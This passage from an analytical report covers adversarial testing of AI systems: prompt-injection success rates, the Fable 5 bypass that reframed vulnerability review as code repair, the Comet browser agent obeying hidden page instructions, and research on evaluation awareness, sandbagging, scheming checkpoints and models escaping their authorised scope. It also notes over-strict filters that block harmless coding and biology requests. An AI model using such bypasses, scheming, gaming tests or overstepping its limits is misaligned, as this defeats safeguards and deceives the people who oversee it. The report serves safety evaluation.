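| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 18% | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 95% | 99% |

Google's newest model is much harder to attack than its older ones, whichever model attacks. Gemini 3.7 Flash never succeeded against it, so a developer who tested with only that attacker might have concluded that the problem was solved. The stronger attacker succeeded on 13 tasks within 150 tries and on 34 within 320. Attacks on Kimi K3 and the two other open models in the study succeeded almost every time.

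For the best-defended models, adaptive attacks by attackers of a given skill are becoming less successful, but better attackers undo part of the gain. The comparison covers only prompt injection, and the Gemini results come from the company that makes the models. Older attackers may still do harm, since many products run on cheaper models.

Some safeguards have held up under adaptive attack. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker tried to get models to disclose confidential information. The strongest safeguards that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed, so a test of 200 rounds would have missed these failures. But a filter on the output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. It probably helped that the filter checks the output regardless of how the attacker worded the request. This works well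 for a known secret, but a check that recognises every kind of harmful advice is much harder to write.

### Are the attackers in these tests realistic?

One objection to adaptive tests is that they give attackers more time, computing power and information than most real ones have. *The Attacker Moves Second* assumed large computing resources in order to test whether a safeguard would hold at all, not how hard it would be to break. In its attacks on filters, the attacking program had access to the filter's confidence score, which many products would hide. Kurakin's attackers also got partial credit for coming close. By contrast, someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never find out what any agent did with it.

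Knowing how MELON worked raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%, though 76% is already high for an attacker without that knowledge.

The conditions of the test can matter even more. With GLM-5.3, an open model, as the attacker, Kurakin and colleagues broke Gemini 3.6 Flash on about 89% of their own tasks within 150 tries. They succeeded on only 6 of 80 AgentDojo tasks, in a test where the attacker's goals were openly malicious, Google's additional defences were switched on, and the attacker had 25 tries. Those conditions are closer to an attack on a finished product, although a patient attacker could make more than 25 tries.

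Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) also lend the objection some support. Their survey of 116 jailbreak attacks lists high costs, dependence on information about the target and poor transfer to well-trained models as common limitations of attacks through the chat interface. The low success rates of the original injections in the browser study suggest that many real attackers don't adapt their attacks to each model, or don't do it well.

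Only one person has to do the hard work of developing a new attack. Attackers can open an account with the product they want to attack, practise on it, and publish or sell what works. The US tests support this, because attacks that red-teamers developed on one set of office tasks also worked on other tasks and in other settings.

Kurakin and colleagues measured how much automated attackers gain from reusing earlier work. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and defender, the attackers succeeded on 9% of tasks without any saved strategies and on 27% when they started with strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model. When they started with none but saved each new success for later tasks, they reached 39%. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, old strategies made almost no difference, but saving new ones raised its success rate from 65% to 95%. The browser study also allowed only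 64 attempts per task, all of which an attacker could automate.

Published attacks can become less effective when developers train new models on them. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from Gray Swan's human competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. A published attack is therefore most useful between its discovery and the next model update. Customers who keep using an older model remain exposed for longer.

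The objection is strongest for a private agent that attackers can't practise on, and much weaker for a public chatbot or browser agent, because anyone with an account can test attacks on it from launch day. The low success rates of real injections are also less reassuring because Chen and colleagues found their examples with an automated classifier and a list of suspicious phrases, so their collection leaves out any injection that got past both.

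## Is the system that was tested the system that is attacked?

Testers and attackers face different systems when there is a version mismatch, which can arise at any point from late training to months after release. Different test results stop applying depending on whether the model, its safeguards, its tools or its settings have changed.

### An earlier checkpoint

Testers often get a checkpoint because the final model doesn't exist yet. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Apollo Research tested an early checkpoint for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal and hides this from its developers. The checkpoint schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, even internally.

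Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compares that checkpoint with the model Anthropic released. When the prompt told the model to pursue a goal above everything else, the two versions' scheming rates were not significantly different. When the prompt only mentioned a goal, or in one task gave none, the released model schemed about half as often. Nobody could have told from the checkpoint alone which result would still apply after further training. Apollo remains unsure whether its advice was right or too cautious.

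Attack test results can become outdated in the same way. Later safety training may stop a jailbreak that worked on the tested checkpoint, while training for another purpose may make the model more likely to comply with requests it refused during testing.

### Models without filters, and filters without the model

OpenAI ran its jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 without the full safeguards, so the score doesn't measure how often an attack on ChatGPT would succeed. It is also a mistake to assume that a filter tested with one model will work as well with another. The activation classifiers in GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra use the model's internal signals, which differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes a classifier for each. A detection rate measured on Sol therefore doesn't apply to Terra, and Luna has no activation classifiers to block an answer while the model is generating it.

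Filters that read text carry over to a new model more easily, but they can also encounter text unlike the examples they were tested on. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on difficult examples from real traffic, its own investigations and synthetic data. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. A new model may word its harmful answers differently from those in the test examples, which could raise or lower these rates.

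Late fixes also create a mismatch between the tested and released systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that a configuration issue in the deployed version prevented UK AISI from verifying GPT-5.5's final safeguards. The institute's earlier finding no longer described the released system, and the institute had no new result to replace it. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports OpenAI's claim that its external red-teaming confirmed that the launch configuration blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks.

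For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations more than a month, starting on 3 June, with a connection that mirrored the finished product. They could also see the monitor's reasoning and the filters' labels, which real attackers can't. This setup was much closer to the system that attackers face, but OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to the testers' findings. An attack that failed in the first week had therefore been tested against a different version of the system from the one in place by the last week.

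### Tools and modes added at launch

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a prompt injection test that covers known attacks through connectors, which link the model to outside services. If a product can also browse the web or remember earlier conversations, attackers can hide instructions in places the test doesn't examine. An instruction saved to memory on Monday, for example, might affect a task on Friday. A good score on the connector test is therefore little evidence that the whole product is secure. Failing the test is more informative, since the agent hijacking attacks that American and British red-teamers developed for a simulated office also worked in other settings.

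OpenAI also sells GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs the same underlying model but uses more computing power on each answer by working in parallel. The company treated most GPT-5.5 results as strong proxies for Pro and tested Pro separately only where it judged that the parallel setting could materially affect the risk. This saves a lot of testing and is sensible when the underlying model is the same, but it requires OpenAI to judge which results will differ before measuring them.

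Tools also change what an attacker needs to achieve. OpenAI writes that serious misuse in cybersecurity takes dozens to hundreds of turns, so a jailbreak that works once isn't much help. If a single refusal ends the task, an attack that gets past the safeguards 95% of the time at each step will complete 100 independent steps only 0.6% of the time, while one that gets past them 99.9% of the time will succeed 90% of the time. Both attacks would do very well in a test with single questions, which is why OpenAI retests the most promising jailbreaks on long agent tasks.

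### Customer settings and fine-tuning

Customers can change a system without changing the model. OpenAI tests whether its models ask the user to confirm before they take risky actions on a computer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 out of 1 for financial transactions and 0.99 for high-stakes communication. But customers who connect through the programming interface can write their own confirmation policy. If a shop tells its agent to pay small invoices without asking, the 0.98 score no longer applies to that agent, and a successful prompt injection can make the agent spend money before anyone sees it. Changing a single setting can also matter. When Cisco turned off reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast, multi-turn attacks succeeded about twice as often.

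Some customers get weaker restrictions by design. OpenAI's trusted access programmes let vetted security researchers and biologists do sensitive work that the public version blocks. Tests of the public version can't show what an attacker could do with an account stolen from one of these researchers. OpenAI keeps monitoring these accounts, still blocks the most dangerous requests, and requires individual members of the cybersecurity programme to turn on extra account security.

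Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so a refusal rate that OpenAI measured before a customer's fine-tuning was measured on a different model from the one the customer now uses. Separate filters may still work, but a classifier that reads the model's internal signals would probably need testing again. OpenAI calls its capability results a lower bound and says that more fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out behaviour that its tests didn't.

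### Changes after release

A model can also change under the same name. OpenAI says it is "continually iterating" on its models and tests recent snapshots of older models for comparison. GPT-5.5 therefore has two sets of scores on the company's collection of difficult prompts, one from its own launch in April and one from the launch of GPT-5.6 in July. Higher scores indicate safer responses.

| Category | GPT-5.5 in April 2026 | GPT-5.5 in July 2026 |
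|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.979 | 0.940 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Extremism | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Self-harm | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| Gore | 0.846 | 0.800 |
| Sexual content | 0.925 | 0.944 |

For violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.1% to 6.0%. It isn't clear how much of the increase came from changes to the model. OpenAI warns that scores vary somewhat between test runs and may differ from those at launch. The scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in these categories are identical in both documents, so either the test stayed the same or OpenAI reused its old results for those models.

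Whatever the cause, a customer who chose GPT-5.5 because of its April scores was relying on numbers that OpenAI no longer reported in July. Customers are unlikely to notice such a change unless they rerun their own tests.

### Why developers need results with and without safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a FAR.AI post, argues that developers should publish results from tests both with and without safeguards. Tests without safeguards show how much harm a model could do if someone got past its protections by jailbreaking it, fine-tuning it or stealing a copy. Tests with safeguards show how well those protections work. A model may look safe only because it knows too little to be dangerous, in which case the same safeguards might not be enough for its successor.

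The researchers demonstrated the argument on four models from 2024 that developers have long since replaced. They asked the models chemistry questions that were related to dangerous knowledge but mild enough not to trigger refusals. Then they rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often the models complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests the model complied with |
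|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 looks as risky as GPT-4o when judged on knowledge alone and as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro when judged on compliance alone, though an attacker who got past o1's safeguards would find it more useful than Gemini. Only GPT-4o exceeded both thresholds, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which Bowen and colleagues chose arbitrarily to show how the method works. They used mild questions because they had no access to models without safeguards.

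The problem they describe still affects capability tests. OpenAI has a set of 60 multiple-choice questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, and it uses an expert score of 80% as a warning level. GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as wrong answers and 83.8% when they counted as right. The score it would get if it answered every question lies somewhere between, so refusals alone could determine whether the model appears to need stronger safeguards.

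OpenAI also tested its best automated universal jailbreak against GPT-5.6 Sol with and without blocking on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without the jailbreak. With blocking on, the attack succeeded 10.0% of the time at first and 0% after OpenAI made further fixes. The 83.0% result shows, as the 0% result alone would not, that the model's own refusals did almost nothing against this attack, so the other safeguards have to stop it every time.

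Testing each layer separately isn't enough either, because it doesn't measure how many requests get past every layer, and an attacker will look for those requests. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the filter catches 80%. If the two fail independently, 2% of harmful requests get past both, but if the filter misses every request that gets past the model, 10% do. OpenAI trains its models' biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that they will make different mistakes, but only a test of the whole system can show whether they do.

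### When a model recognises a test

A test of the right system can still mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently as a result. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt accordingly. O’Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* separates two results. The model may deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging, or it may act safer and more cooperative than it otherwise would.

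The simplest way to measure a model's awareness of being tested is to read its written reasoning and count how often it mentions a test. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. UK AISI, which tested whether Sol would sabotage safety research, found such awareness in 3.2% of samples in one test and 9% in another. The two organisations' rates aren't comparable because their test scenarios differ.

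A falling rate may not mean that the model notices tests less often, since it could be noticing them just as often without writing it down. According to Apollo Research, Anthropic examined the internal signals of Claude Mythos Preview and found unwritten signs that it was aware of being tested 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. OpenAI's own measure rose slightly from GPT-5.5 to Sol, while Apollo's fell. OpenAI's measure counts what the company calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model.

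Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. In about 70% of samples in one of Apollo's tests, Sol was completely wrong about the test's purpose. The best evidence that noticing can have an effect comes from an experiment in which Apollo and OpenAI directly edited the reasoning of o3, an older model. Removing thoughts about being in an evaluation raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A test that o3 recognised would therefore have made the model look considerably better than it was.

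A dispute over GPT-6 Astra shows why this makes a perfect score hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs of what appears to be the same test. If so, the 0% could mean that Astra respects limits or that it recognised the test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a statement to it that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

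Jailbreak tests are less vulnerable to this problem. If a red-teamer gets usable harmful instructions, the attack has worked, even if the model wrote that it was being tested. A refusal is weaker evidence, since the model might have refused only because it suspected a test. But a real attacker's messages look much like a red-teamer's, so a model that is suspicious of one will probably be suspicious of both. Filters that read only the text work the same way in both cases.

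Test awareness matters more when testers try prompt injection on agents, because a simulated inbox can be unconvincing. An agent that detects the simulation might ignore a hidden instruction that it would follow in a real inbox. It might also follow one because nothing seems to be at stake, and the test would then exaggerate the danger. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, can indirectly weaken protection against attacks, because developers choose safeguards based on how capable a model seems. Apollo tested Sol for sandbagging by giving it a reason to answer wrongly, but Sol's accuracy didn't drop.

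### Is the release date the right deadline?

In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that waiting until release to test a model is often too late. Testing before sale makes sense for cars and toys because they mainly endanger the people who use them, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest, along with better forecasts, stronger security and more openness about unreleased models. It still considered testing before release necessary, but not sufficient.

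The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that testing itself can cause harm. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models involved were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, running without guardrails, and that Hugging Face had no part in the test. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it to a test flight in which a new aeroplane falls on people who weren't aboard.

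This makes FAR.AI's recommendation harder to carry out, because the tests developers need to run without safeguards are also the riskiest. California's law is little help because, according to Transformer, it requires developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use but sets no minimum standard for what they do.

### What testing during training can add

*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (Apollo Research, July 2026) proposes that outside assessors examine the later stages of training as well as the final model, because signs of scheming may have disappeared by the final checkpoint. A scheming model can escape detection only if it avoids visible misbehaviour while its developers are watching and they can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do elsewhere. Apollo thinks a model may first have to learn to do this during training, when its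 attempts are clumsier and its reasoning is easier to read.

Assessors could test a series of checkpoints, inspect the training data and rewards, or review the developer's decisions. Reviewing decisions matters because developers often respond to bad behaviour by adding training examples that discourage it. After enough rounds, this may teach the model to hide the warning signs. The assessors embedded at OpenAI can now do some of these checks.

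Nobody knows how often scheming would be visible in training but much harder to find afterwards. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* puts the chance at somewhat above 50% in an appendix to its LessWrong version. That is a personal estimate, and Apollo has a professional interest in the work it recommends.

Apollo argues that the assessments wouldn't delay a release because they can run alongside training. But assessors would see some of a developer's most valuable secrets, and outsiders can't become good at the work until developers let them practise. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

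For attacks by outsiders, the main drawback of testing early is that the results may not hold for the final model, as happened with half of Apollo's results for Claude Opus 4. This is a bigger problem when testers find nothing. Finding a jailbreak in a checkpoint gives engineers more time to fix it, and testers can rerun it on the final model in minutes. But if the search finds nothing, testers have to repeat it, because the final model may have weaknesses that the checkpoint lacked.

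Early testing is therefore a useful addition to testing the final system, but a poor substitute for it. Suppose the team with 480 runs in the earlier example used 400 of them on a checkpoint. If the remaining 80 runs, on the final system, produced no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be nearly 4%, instead of the 0.6% from 480 runs without a failure.

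## Can releasing a system to users serve as its adversarial test?

Releasing a system removes the risk of testing the wrong version, because attackers get exactly what the developer shipped. Some developers therefore treat release as part of testing. They release a system, watch what goes wrong, fix it, and apply the lessons to the next, more capable model. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment.

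### What real use can reveal

OpenAI's early predictions of how people would misuse its models were poor. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company wrote that its early work on GPT-3, a 2020 language model, focused on disinformation, but the misuse it then caught included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play. A year later, in *Our approach to AI safety*, it argued that developers have to learn from real use because no amount of research and testing can predict every way people will use or abuse a model.

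The number of users supports this argument. In the earlier example, 500 outsiders did more searching in a weekend than the red team had done before launch. Users also speak more languages and know more trades than any group a developer could hire.

Some failures hardly appear until people use the system. OpenAI needed real traffic to measure the error in its worst replay forecast for GPT-5.4. A better-known example is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the update did well in automated evaluations and small trials with users, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Users soon complained that the model flattered them, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

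Release is also a good test for false alarms, since real users send the harmless requests that a filter should let through. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it expected to block fewer harmless requests as testing continued after launch, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

### What this kind of test needs

Few attacks are as easy to catch and fix as the flattering update was. Anyone could see the failure, the people who noticed it wanted OpenAI to fix it, and the company could go back to the old version within days.

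A developer can learn from an attack only if it has a record of the conversation and some way to recognise the attack in it. Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days to study jailbreaks, even though the policy has hurt it with customers. If people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer has no record of their conversations.

For release to serve as a test, the harm from a failure also has to be small or reversible. OpenAI could withdraw a model that flattered people, but no developer can take back instructions for a weapon or an email that a hijacked agent has already forwarded. It may be reasonable to find out from users whether an assistant recommends the wrong café, but not whether a model will help build a biological weapon.

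Patches have to arrive before an attack spreads. If one person uses a new jailbreak on the first day and daily uses double from then on, a fix after four days comes after 15 uses, and a fix after ten days comes after 1,023.

Finally, release can serve as an adversarial test only if attackers reveal themselves while the developer can still limit the damage. Hobbyists often do because they want credit for what they found, but someone planning a theft has good reason to keep quiet.

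### Claude Fable 5's first three days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers that screen for cybersecurity requests. When they block one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the classifiers block many requests that were probably harmless. This "safety margin" was much larger than in any earlier Anthropic launch.

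Before launch, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives some of the company's figures. A bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and found two jailbreaks, each of which worked only for a specific task. Automated attacks of up to 400 turns, in which the attacker could go back a step whenever the system blocked it, had a success rate of 5.4%, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks in that test were simple, and Anthropic said it had not yet seen an attack succeed on more complex and realistic ones.

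Several organisations that tested Fable 5 independently after its launch could not fully evaluate it because its safeguards made it refuse some of their prompts or pass them to Opus 4.8, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got useful information about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from the model, and posted screenshots. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems.

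Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found another way around Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request and described it in her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to repair the code. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic later added that in one case the model had written code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability.

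Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials on Thursday, 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted the government that evening or the next morning. Amazon has said little in public, but a spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share the details. It isn't clear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* cites a Politico source who suggested that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

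Accounts of the next day differ. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models.

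The order covered foreigners in the United States because US export law treats giving them access to controlled technology as an export to their home country, as the law firm Steptoe explains. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its employees were foreign nationals. It switched off both models for everyone, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

### The fix and its cost

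Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report. On 26 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for selected organisations. It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models*.

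Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. That rate, like a score on a regression suite, doesn't measure how often a reworded version of the technique would get through. Anthropic also reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

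Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't give a rate. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are the daily work of defending software. Organisations that don't qualify for Mythos 5 now get a weaker model for some of that work, while attackers can use foreign models or models without such filters.

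Users also complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions after its return. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate requests, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* later described changes to the biology classifier. In September, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Fable 5.1 that the new model would allow some vulnerability discovery. The company took months to loosen the filters it had tightened after a failure.

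### A serious miss or a minor bypass?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, gave the administration's side the day after the directive. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei had refused. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, which Sacks compared to a cyberweapon, so he considered any bypass serious. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. Some Democrats shared the concern, including Senator Mark Kelly, who called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning".

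Anthropic argued that Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak of little use to attackers. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also warned that if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall, no developer could release a new model.

Moussouris went further and denied that this was a bypass at all, arguing that defenders need a model to fix bugs and check the fixes. Kahn (2026) reports in *Fix this code* that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that other models could do similar reviews. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, which would mean the other signatories were judging it from descriptions. Kahn also points out that the model had to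 find the vulnerabilities to repair them, and that an attacker could use the same process to look for weaknesses.

Both sides can be partly right because they were judging different things. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that what Amazon obtained was not dangerous. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have obtained, because Amazon used known and planted vulnerabilities, which weaker models might also find. A better test would apply the technique to code with vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds but the weaker models don't. If Fable 5 found them too, the bypass would have given the public an ability that Anthropic meant to restrict. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability. Moussouris saw only ordinary defensive work in the report, though Anthropic had invited her to read it.

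The export order is poor evidence of how serious the bypass was, since officials may have had other reasons for it. According to Financial Express, the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the same method, though its evidence for this was unclear. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised Chinese access with it. If the suspicion was correct, the attackers the government feared most had been using the jailbreak without telling anyone, and it became known only because a friendly company revealed it.

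Of the four kinds of miss, an under-tested attack fits best. Disguising a forbidden request as a harmless one is among the oldest kinds of jailbreak, so Anthropic's testers must have tried versions of it during those thousands of hours. They may have put most of their effort into universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic considered the greatest danger. If a tester found this version and Anthropic judged it harmless enough to ship, it was an accepted risk instead. The company said at launch that perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, but that doesn't show it knew about this particular weakness.

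The release worked better as a test than the argument about it suggests. An outside team found a gap within three days, Anthropic could switch the model off in hours, and it had a fix less than three weeks later. But Anthropic learned of the gap from a business partner's report, so this doesn't show that its monitoring would have caught a hostile user who found the same gap.

### A public trial with limits

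Anthropic had earlier had many attackers test a safeguard without exposing customers to the results. The safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, consists of filters trained on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about what is allowed. In 2024, the company invited people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They had two months to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak, for a reward of up to $15,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

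The prototype "refused too many harmless queries" and was expensive to run. Anthropic built a cheaper version that refused fewer harmless requests. From 3 to 10 February 2025, it let anyone attack a public demonstration of this version with eight levels, each a question about chemical weapons. This time, four of the 339 participants passed every level. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic classed as borderline.

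| Trial | Scale | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype bounty, 2024 | 183 participants | Over 3,000 | None |
| Public demonstration, February 2025 | 339 participants | 3,700 | One, plus one borderline |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, published January 2026 | 198,000 attempts | 1,700 | None |
| Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | About 100,000 attempts | 1,000 | None, but two task-specific jailbreaks |

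Luck could explain the difference, even if the second system was no weaker. If attackers need an average of 3,700 hours to find a universal jailbreak, they have a 44% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The rules also differed, and some participants in the demonstration may have been more skilled than anyone in the bounty.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later system that refused only about 0.05% of harmless requests in real traffic. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in it and no universal jailbreak, but they spent about half as long as the participants in the demonstration. The Fable 5 bounty was even shorter and concerned cybersecurity instead of chemical weapons. Because of these differences, the table can't show how much stronger the safeguards became.

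The demonstration let Anthropic find a universal jailbreak, an under-tested attack, in time. Anthropic had looked for this kind of attack for thousands of hours without success, but a larger and more varied group found one within a week. Participants knew that they were attacking a test system, Anthropic could study every conversation, and the prize gave participants a reason to explain what they had done. The demonstration therefore had most of the benefits of release without most of its dangers. The system's answer to a chemical question could still have done harm, which is a reason to choose test questions carefully.

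### A browser agent that followed instructions on web pages

A flaw in a released product can leave users exposed even if it is fixed quickly. Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in AI assistant, in July 2025. Later that month, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, found that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, the assistant didn't separate the user's request from the text on the page, so instructions hidden in that text could make it act on other websites where the user was logged in, including their email.

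According to Brave's *Agentic Browser Security* (2025), Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity released a first fix on 27 July. Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be gone, so Brave described it publicly on 20 August. Brave then tested further and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully prevented this kind of attack. Brave competes with Perplexity, which might describe these events differently.

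Prompt injection was well known by 2025, and a web page is an obvious place for it. Perplexity either didn't test Comet's assistant against hostile pages, which would make this an untested attack, or knew about the weakness and released Comet anyway, which would make it an accepted risk. The first fix was a separate testing failure, because Perplexity knew exactly which attack it had to stop and still didn't try enough variations. Whatever got past the fix was therefore an under-tested attack.

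Attacks on Comet were also harder to detect than chatbot jailbreaks, which leave the harmful answer in the conversation for the developer to find. When a web page hijacks a browser agent, the agent acts through the user's own accounts, and its actions may look like things the user asked for, so the victim might not notice for weeks, or ever.

### Beta, staged release, bounty or full release

A developer can call almost any launch a test, but the people it puts at risk and the ways to stop it vary considerably.

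| Type | Who is exposed | Who consented | What the developer can log | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Participants, if the test system is separate from real customers | Participants, under published rules | Every attempt, linked to a participant | The end date, or a finding that the rules define as serious |
| Beta release | Early users and anyone whose data they handle | Users, if they understood the warning | Use that the beta's terms allow it to keep | The developer's judgement, often with no limit set beforehand |
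| Staged release | A larger group at each stage | Users, but perhaps only by accepting ordinary terms | Use at each stage, compared with the last | A decision before each new stage |
| Full release | All users and many people who never use the system | Users who accepted the terms | What privacy rules allow, and nothing if people run the model themselves | A patch, a withdrawal or a government order |

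Consent is weakest for people who don't use the product. Someone who installs a beta browser agent may accept that it makes mistakes, but the friends whose emails it can read have not agreed to that risk. Neither has a company whose software an attacker breaks into with a jailbroken model. A bug bounty largely avoids this problem by using invented data and test accounts.

Staged release limits the damage only if each stage is large enough to reveal a problem before the next begins. Suppose an attack affects one session in 100,000. A stage with 10,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and the developer may not notice it. After a million sessions, at least one case is almost certain. A developer who finds no attacks in the first stage has mostly learned that the attack isn't common.

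The groups also have to be comparable. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders in April 2026 and released Fable 5 to the public in June. Although this resembles a staged release, the defenders were trusted users, and the safeguards that Fable 5 depended on were new. Anthropic could learn a lot about the model's abilities from the first stage, but very little about how well those safeguards would resist attacks from the public.

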